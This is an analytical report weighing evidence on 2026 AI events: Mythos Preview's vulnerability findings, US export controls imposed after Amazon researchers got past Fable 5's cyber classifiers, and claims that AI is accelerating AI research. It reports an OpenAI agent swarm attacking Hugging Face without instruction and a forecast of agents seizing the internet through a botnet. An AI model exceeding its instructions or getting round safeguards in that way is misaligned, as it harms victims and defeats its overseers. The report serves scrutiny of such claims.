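Tests on real software cover the whole task, including the search for vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to search Firefox 150 and repaired the 271 vulnerabilities that turned up. Its earlier search of Firefox 148, with Opus 4.6, had produced less than a tenth of that number. The two searches covered different versions, and perhaps involved different amounts of effort, so they are not a clean comparison of the models. Mozilla had little to gain from publicising 271 vulnerabilities in its own product. The same update quotes XBOW, a company that tests security with AI, calling the model a "significant step up" on its benchmark of attacks on websites.

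The results were very different for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability.

Even a sample of five reports is enough to conflict with Anthropic's overall figures. By 22 May reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source vulnerabilities that the model had rated high or critical, and found 90.6% to be real. If that rate had applied to curl, the chance that two or fewer of the five reports would be real, counting the ordinary bug as one, would have been below 1%. The most likely explanation is that curl was already unusually clean. Other tools had searched it, including AISLE's, which had contributed five confirmed vulnerabilities. When code has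 fewer real flaws, a tool still produces some false alarms, so a larger share of its reports are false. A maintainer may also apply a stricter standard than a reviewer hired by Anthropic.

The model's severity ratings held up much less well than its detection of flaws. In April contractors had agreed exactly with 89% of the ratings they checked. Of the 1,752 flaws in May, only 62.4% turned out to be high or critical. Garrity, who works for the security-data company VulnCheck, examined the ledger of findings Anthropic had published by late summer. Among those that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers have some incentive to play down flaws in their own work, and Garrity's company has an interest in the market for such ratings. Even so, agreement with Claude's ratings fell across the three samples.

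The total is still in the thousands, since the model had rated 6,202 open-source flaws as high or critical by May, and half of that is about 3,100. Anthropic's partners reported more than 10,000 further flaws of that severity in their own software, but no outside body has reviewed those counts as a whole.

Almost five months after the announcement, Anthropic listed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had entered its ledger. Software makers had fixed 202 of these, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity took the larger number of withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its findings were real. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 2,100 reports were still waiting for a fix. Withdrawals make up only 9% of the ledger, which fits Anthropic's figure if nearly all the waiting reports are valid. If they turn out like the ones already settled, fewer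 than half are valid. Fixing a flaw takes longer than rejecting a bad report, so the true rate is probably between those two, but it isn't yet clear from the ledger where. The ledger's count of 202 fixed flaws also conflicts with Anthropic's dashboard, which counted 421.

Critics also note that, by Garrity's count, under 1% of the findings had been fixed. That share depends mostly on how many people are available to check reports and write fixes. Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

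### Which parts of the claim held

Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning flaws into working exploits. AISI measured a large advance when it tested the model itself, and results on the two benchmarks are consistent with this. The model also found real vulnerabilities in software that people had examined for decades, and maintainers confirmed them by issuing patches. Both claims can now be supported without trusting Anthropic's announcement, although anyone who believed it in April was relying on an unusually short list of published examples.

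The claim that AI surpasses all but the most skilled people has weaker support. AISI compared the model with an estimate of how long experts would need, and nobody has published a side-by-side trial of security specialists and the model on the same work. The claim still gained official backing. On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury jointly warned that the best current models already exceeded a skilled practitioner's abilities, at greater speed and lower cost, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). The three bodies had access to expert advice from elsewhere in government, so their statement may rest on unpublished evidence, but readers can't treat it as a separate measurement without knowing what that evidence was.

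Anthropic was right that its lead would be short. By June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). AISI had already counted OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month as Mythos Preview, as a second large jump. On 6 October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's access rules with a scheme under which security professionals can apply to use its newest models, which should allow many more people to check what the models do.

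The April meetings could not establish whether the model could break into a large bank, which was the question bankers had most reason to care about. AISI's simulations lacked the staff who watch a bank's network and the tools that block suspicious activity. On 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England declared that British finance was "prepared" for the new models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This reassurance was no better as evidence, because the group included the institutions whose readiness was in question. AISI said it would build simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would come much closer to testing both the danger and the preparation.

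## US export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company shut them off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In April, US officials had only warned banks about Claude Mythos Preview. Controls that lead a company to withdraw its models are a much stronger reaction, and this time some of the government's own specialists had worked with Anthropic's technology. If official action can ever show outsiders that an AI model is dangerous, this should be one of the best examples.

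### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did that day. He also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other laboratories.

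The two sides describe the next day differently. David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune (2026)). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for all users.

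The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the text in News Times (2026), it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Harvard Law Review called it a secret letter, and the public could not read it until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

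### The stated reason and the published evidence

Sacks publicly attributed the controls to a jailbreak found by a "highly credible" partner of both Anthropic and the government. Officials gave no evidence for this reason, but they did give a reason, so *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) goes a little too far when its headline says that the Commerce Department never explained the controls. The department declined to comment, and Amazon said that it does not share the details of such discussions.

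Nearly all the published evidence came from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to play the problem down. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The statement left out that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic reported later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). According to that later account, every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

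If the retests are sound, a much weaker model would have produced the same output, so Amazon's finding is almost no evidence that Fable 5 had let anyone use the special abilities of Mythos. But the retests do not show that the bypass would have failed on harder targets. Anthropic also did not describe how it ran them, which matters because AISLE's experiments in April had shown how much small models benefit when testers hand them the right piece of code.

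Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and called the government's response wildly disproportionate, according to The Decoder. She thought the researchers had used the model for defensive work and had not found a jailbreak. Anthropic had chosen her to read the report, but she gave her judgement under her own name, and other specialists could contradict it if the report became public.

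### Danger, politics or advertising

The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the controls on itself. A company that describes its product as a munition in every press release, he wrote, will eventually find that "a government takes you at your word" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). If he was right, officials were acting on Anthropic's description of its models, so the controls cannot confirm that description, although some observers took them as a sign of how dangerous the models were.

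Others suspected political motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using its models. On the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) noted that investors who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models were now cheering on a president who had done so. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was aimed specifically at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness about national security. He also pointed out that the administration wanted to sell advanced AI chips to China.

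Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and a later event gives his denial some support. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that in the last full week of June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, which suggests it complied for the time being. The government may therefore have treated the two companies alike, asking each to hold back and ordering Anthropic only when it declined. But by then critics had accused officials of singling out Anthropic, so the officials also had a reason to look even-handed.

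The idea that the controls were good advertising has the least support. The newsletter Generalist reported that some people expected the clash to be "good for business", because Claude's revenue had risen after the Pentagon's label, but its own view was that the order hurt the company. The order stopped Anthropic from selling the two models for more than two weeks, and Kahn expected some investors to lose enthusiasm. The company also argued in public that what Fable 5 had done was ordinary, which would not help to advertise it. However, it did not withdraw its claims about the underlying model. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

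The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the model without its safeguards and the other concerns what users could get past those safeguards. Much of the argument in June confused the two. Amazon's report was about a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but many people read the government's response as a finding about the power of Mythos.

### Reports of flaws in secret systems

On the day that Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA), as his source. Warner was arguing for mandatory tests of the best models before release.

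*The Economist* printed the quotation, and social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. Testers had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks, and nobody had attacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, then said it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally, since the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

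Joshi presented this as his own inference, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* repeated it as fact, so the correction lost its qualifications just as the original claim had. The article also dated the test to 11 June, the date of Warner's hearing, and suggested that the test was the missing context for the controls.

On 23 June an anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a more modest version for *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had run the tests together and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House and the Defense Department did not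 immediately answer questions from Reuters for *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). The next day, the summary of TechRadar's article by Fadilpašić (2026), *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, stated that "the US Government confirmed what the community already knows", though the confirmation came from one anonymous official.

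Warner and the official both said that the tests took place and that Mythos helped find flaws quickly, but only Warner said that it had broken in. Rudd, the head of the NSA, gains little by telling a senator who oversees him that his networks are weak, so his briefing deserves some weight, even secondhand. But nobody has said how many flaws the testers found, how serious they were, or what the same people would have found in the same time without Mythos, which is the comparison needed to measure how much it helped.

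### What the government may have known

In June the US government knew more than the public. It had the results of the tests on its own systems, and the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings. As with the security agency in the waterworks case, this knowledge helps outsiders only if officials would not have imposed the controls had the evidence been reassuring.

Anthropic says it worked with the US government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Officials could have imposed export controls then, but they did so three days after the launch, about a day after Amazon's warning. The warning therefore probably caused the order, although the test results might also have reached decision-makers that week. If the warning did cause the order, the most important evidence was a report that Anthropic and Moussouris had also read.

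The NSA's review might still have been informative, because the agency's specialists could judge the report and had experience with Mythos. According to The AI Daily Brief, which summarised reporting by Politico, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, called the review "proof" when Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards, but they disagreed about how much else the same method could unlock. An NSA finding on that point would be valuable, but the public knows only that officials who wanted the model withdrawn called the review "proof".

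The Decoder, citing Axios, reported that at least five other companies had contacted senior officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning. Their warnings would strengthen the evidence considerably if they had found their own ways past the safeguards, but they may only have heard about the one Amazon found. Amazon's warning is fairly credible evidence that the gap in the safeguards was real, because Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had reason to hope it was not, but it is not evidence that Amazon wanted the model withdrawn.

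The most alarming private information was a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Fortune (2026) repeated this from Semafor, whose unnamed sources did not make clear what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. A government might well keep such intelligence secret, and if the suspicion was correct, the haste would make sense. Even so, it would not show that the bypass gave the group anything they could not get from another model.

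In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Officials from several agencies had consulted one another on calls on 12 June, but in a formal review the agencies would have compared their secret evidence and recorded their doubts. Given the lack of a review and the speed of the decision, officials would probably have issued the order based on Amazon's report alone. An outsider can conclude that Fable 5's safeguards had a gap, which Anthropic admitted, but can learn little from the order about what Mythos 5 can do.

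### Why the government lifted the controls

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including over 100 American companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government", which is too vague to explain why it lifted the controls.

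| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| New safeguards | Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | It covers one technique, and the department also asked for much broader promises |
| New evidence | Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things | The company had already argued this on 12 June |
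| Pressure | Over 100 security specialists and a letter to Lutnick from Congress (2026) questioned the order | No official has said that it made a difference |
| A change of mind | Anthropic says that government testers thought even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong | The testers have not published their results |

New safeguards are the best-supported explanation for Fable 5's return, because Sacks named the condition in advance. In mid-June he wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that the model could return. Anthropic fixed it, and the model returned. The fix included a new classifier that blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

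But Anthropic agreed to more than a repair, and both sides had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the model. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. It says some of this continues earlier work. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Lutnick also reserved the right in his letter to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce" and noted that open hostility with the administration could have hindered Anthropic's share sale.

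Not all of the pressure on the government was well argued. The security specialists wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good", and that taking away the best defensive tools was dangerous. But if other models are about as good, defenders lose little when one becomes unavailable, and many of those who signed said they regularly used other models.

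According to one claim in the table, government testers found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. The testers belong to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that had evaluated DeepSeek. If the claim is true, the department's own experts had grounds to doubt its order. But strong safeguards can still have a gap, and the only account of CAISI's opinion comes from the company it tested.

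Anthropic announced changes to the safeguards during those weeks but none to the underlying model. Mythos 5 had the same abilities on 9 June, when the government allowed its release, on 12 June, when it forbade foreigners to use it, and on 1 July. The order was therefore little evidence of how dangerous the model was, and lifting it added none. CAISI could help outsiders more by publishing how often its testers got past each version of the safeguards and what they obtained, which it could do without revealing their methods.

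## Claims that AI is speeding up AI research, and calls to slow it, July–December 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the leading AI companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon backed him.

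Specialists could argue about Fable 5 in June because some had used it. Outsiders have more trouble checking how fast research moves inside a company, because the company holds the records and the newest models. Until an outside group published its findings in November, the public had little evidence beyond the companies' own reports and the alarm their employees expressed.

### Four claims in one phrase

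People who said that AI was speeding up AI research meant at least four different things.

The most modest claim is that AI writes most of the code. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was already true at major AI companies. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI, a figure that METR's *Notes* repeat.

A stronger claim is that AI leads part of the research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of its AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, using its own models to make the ratings. On 6 September, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern". This claim is similar because the intern does well-defined tasks while people choose the priorities.

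Amodei's argument depends on a third claim, that models are improving faster overall, which doesn't follow from the other two. A researcher who spends half her week writing code would finish her projects at most twice as fast if AI wrote all of it instantly and her other work took as long as before. She might gain less if her experiments had to wait for computing power.

The boldest claim is that the process sustains itself without people, with each generation of AI building a better one. "Recursive self-improvement" can mean this or something much weaker. Amodei used the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation, and wrote that it was "starting to happen". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defined it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without any human intervention. Readers with that definition in mind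 will think Amodei claimed much more than he did. LaCroix and colleagues described the same problem with words such as "reasoning". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the stricter sense "full" recursive self-improvement, which helps avoid this confusion.

### Reactions, and the figures behind them

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it added on the speed of research |
|---|---|---|
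| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Support from people inside the companies |
| 6 September | OpenAI announces its "research intern" | OpenAI's own measurements |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Links to earlier accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| The following days | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis support him; President Trump rejects a slowdown | Short statements |
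| September | Anthropic publishes the 26% figure | New ratings, made by its own models |
| 23 September | Amodei and Altman brief the UN Security Council | A wider audience |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Promises of oversight |
| 5 November | METR reports on Anthropic | New analysis of unpublished data |
| November | Anthropic's report on its model Mythos 5.2 | An updated estimate |
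| November | Amodei's second essay | Proposals for legislation |

Four of these events included new figures, all based on data that OpenAI or Anthropic had collected on its own work. The others mostly repeated or endorsed the companies' earlier claims. The Security Council briefing is not independent support for Amodei and Altman, because it came from them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who doesn't run an AI company, also briefed Congress.

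The companies also cited one another. Amodei linked to a page by OpenAI to show that the speed-up was happening "across the industry". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, then agreed with him on the need to pace frontier development and promised to admit independent evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan. Altman's agreement might reflect OpenAI's private data, but he gave none in his statement.

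The White House accord is not evidence that officials believed AI was speeding up AI research. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump had rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". A government can ask companies for better controls and still hope that they speed up. Amodei nevertheless described the accord in his second essay as advocating steps similar to his own, which is accurate with regard to evaluators.

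The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, but not that AI has sped up research. Amodei connected the two concerns only in a forecast. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same inclinations and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The speed of research affects how soon that could happen. Some accounts also misreported the incident. Outlook India described it as the misbehaviour of an agent in "a joint project" between OpenAI and Hugging Face, although Hugging Face was the victim.

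### From more code to faster researchers

Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is a measurement of output, so it might seem a better guide than anybody's opinion. In a note for METR (2026), published in July, the researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much faster it implied that individual researchers had become. His model has two equations:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

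U is the researcher's overall gain, g is how much faster she codes with AI, and β is the weight of coding in her work, equal to the share of her time she used to spend on it. M is the increase in code, here 8. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other inputs, such as ideas and analysis. At 0 it can't at all. Kwa needs the second equation because the increase in code reflects both faster coding and a change in the hours researchers spend on it.

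When σ is 1, the equations reduce to U = 8^β, so someone who used to spend half her time coding becomes 2.8 times as productive, and someone who spent a third becomes twice as productive. Nobody knows the true value of σ, but it has little effect on U here. For the researcher who spent half her time coding, U is 2.7 if σ is 0.5 and 2.9 if σ is 2. If code substitutes easily for other work, a smaller speed-up in coding is enough to explain the eightfold increase, but each bit of speed-up also raises her productivity more. These effects nearly cancel when M is close to e², about 7.4.

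The result depends much more on what the eightfold increase consists of. The model assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI writes wordier programs, or people now merge tools they wouldn't have bothered to build before, the useful increase might be fourfold, and the researcher who spent half her time coding would be twice as productive instead of 2.8 times. A reader replying to the note on the forum LessWrong described a different bottleneck, saying their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Kwa presented the conclusion as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

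Even a correct estimate of U would apply only to individual researchers. A laboratory whose researchers are all twice as productive may not improve its models twice as fast, because it also needs computing power for experiments.

### What staff report about themselves

Employees' estimates are much higher. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's researchers reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity at the median, and the average for Mythos was fourfold. By October, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express reported. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People had answered informal questions on Slack with little effort, and an individual's productivity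 gain is not the same as the company's.

Such answers may overstate the gain. Todd points to an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that labour productivity had really risen about 1.6-fold when staff were reporting a fourfold gain. In a wider survey by METR (2026), participants reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work. The difference is plausible, since people may do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, even if those tasks are worth little.

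A controlled experiment should show how much AI speeds up developers, but such experiments have become hard to run. METR (2026) tried again, asking developers to do some tasks with AI and some without, and concluded that the results were unreliable. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably left the study with people whom AI helped less. Their refusals show that they like the tools, but not how much faster they work with them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not measure the time people spent on a task while running several agents at once.

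### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, and they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but got free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse the data.

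METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale on which GPT-5 scored 150. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to the long quotations in TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If that's right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its former pace.

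METR judged that models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also reflects uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper. Another is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

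| Estimate | What it describes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff, October | Their own productivity | About 12 times |
| Kwa | A researcher's productivity, from merged code | Over 2 times |
| Greenblatt | Labour productivity, when staff reported 4 times | About 1.6 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models | Growth in index scores | 1.9 times |
| METR, all developers' models | Growth in index scores | 1.4 times |

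Readers can't check the figure of 1.9 because part of it comes from models that Anthropic had not released. TheZvi concedes that the public models alone are also consistent with Mythos being a single jump while the underlying pace stayed the same. The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to verify. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests, so rising scores can exaggerate how much more useful a model has become. However, Infobae reports METR's view that the pace could rise further if AI takes over more research tasks.

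A faster pace can have causes other than AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, a change in how companies train AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause at Anthropic. It thought causes other than AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would still have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the additional help from AI.

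Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removals made the work harder to check, and said the details were also commercially sensitive.

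METR's verdict still has some value as evidence because Anthropic could delete the evidence but not the main conclusions. METR would presumably have published the opposite finding if it had reached one, which testers who must keep their results confidential could not do. TheZvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. A finding that contradicts the evaluators' expectations is more convincing than one they predicted. However, METR started from scores that Anthropic had computed, and wrote that its researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain about how to interpret much of the hidden evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

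### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold for AI research at a doubling of the rate of progress. The company therefore had a reason to want its estimate to fall below that threshold. It also had a reason to want investors to see fast progress, because a share sale was coming.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating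 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" what was happening.

When journalists retold Amodei's testimony on biological weapons in 2023, they dropped caveats that would have weakened the claim. In this case, Anthropic itself left out a caveat that would have strengthened its claim, before anyone had retold it. A few weeks later, its chief executive wrote that AI was advancing "drastically faster". The two statements do not quite contradict each other, but reading only one would have given a very different picture from reading only the other.

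In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The estimates rose during the autumn. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 or more but found no sustained doubling. The estimate was 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. According to TheZvi, it was 1.88 in the November card for Mythos 5.2, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic recalculated the trend 100 times and got 2 or more in 32 of the results, but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

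A day after releasing the model, Anthropic announced in an update to its share-sale documents that it had met the threshold after all. The rule applies when the company can "observe or expect" a certain acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so its claim to have met the threshold was a forecast. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4's biology risks in 2025, it had been enough that the company could not rule out the danger. By that standard, 32 results out of 100 would have been ample reason to treat Mythos 5.2 as over the threshold, whatever Anthropic expected of future models.

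The estimates of 1.7, 1.9 and 1.88 all use Anthropic's index, so they are not three independent confirmations. If the index overstates progress on real research, it will have misled both Anthropic and METR. A different kind of measurement, made by people who don't depend on Anthropic's scores, would add more evidence than a fourth estimate close to two.

### Whether the process could sustain itself

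Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their work mostly by assisting them, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Whether the process can sustain itself depends on whether AI speeds up research by more than research gets harder. In METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduce a July paper that models this question. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each doubling of a model's research ability doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each further doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes eighteen months and the third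 more than two years. Progress speeds up in the first case and slows in the second, although AI helps just as much in both.

A single year of faster progress fits either case. METR saw no shortage of data, computing power or new methods serious enough to stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic then removed this analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't judge the evidence that matters most for a forecast.

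TheZvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quoted Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude could lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it by the end of that year. TheZvi also listed ways such estimates could fail. Todd's projection extrapolates from ratings by Anthropic's own models of who led each piece of work. A rising share of research led by Claude would also not show that research was getting faster, since AI may first take over work that wasn't slowing it down.

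### How costly is it to ask for a slowdown?

Executives who profit from better models have an obvious interest in opposing a slowdown, so their support for one might carry extra weight. They also know more than the public about what happens in their laboratories. TheZvi argues that outsiders should have listened to people with inside information, who had long been "shouting from the rooftops" that the situation was grim, and that METR's report should not have surprised anybody who did. METR's finding does support the insiders on the direction of change. But alarmed employees are more likely than calm ones to write letters, so the number of public warnings is a poor measure of how many insiders agree.

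Supporters of Amodei's plan also had little to lose. The slowdown would depend on companies coordinating, and Amodei wrote that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Alberto thought that OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier. If he was right, Altman and Amodei could keep their lead under such a plan, while Musk and Hassabis might hope to catch up. All four could sensibly have supported a coordinated slowdown even if they thought that AI was doing little to speed up research.

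Some people read the essay as marketing before Anthropic's share sale. The timing fits, and a company whose product improves itself is an attractive investment. But a company can advertise rapid progress without asking anyone to limit it, and a legal limit would reduce the value of the shares. Anthropic's motives for inviting evaluators also don't change the scores METR measured.

Embedded evaluators are the riskiest part of the plan for companies so far. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same. METR's two November reports came from a separate arrangement, which McCandlish says began well before Amodei's pledge, but they show what evaluators may find. Within weeks of a planned share sale, METR reported publicly that Anthropic had understated the pace of its research. A company that expected inspection to disprove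 its claims would have been less likely to take that risk.

In an exchange that TheZvi reprints, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, doubted that Anthropic's actions matched its words. He cited the company's deals for $500 billion of computing power, its own chip team, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its decision to drop a commitment to slow or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Amodei replied that the first three were ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made, including holding back Mythos-class models from February to June, blocking so many biology questions that biologists joked about it, and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

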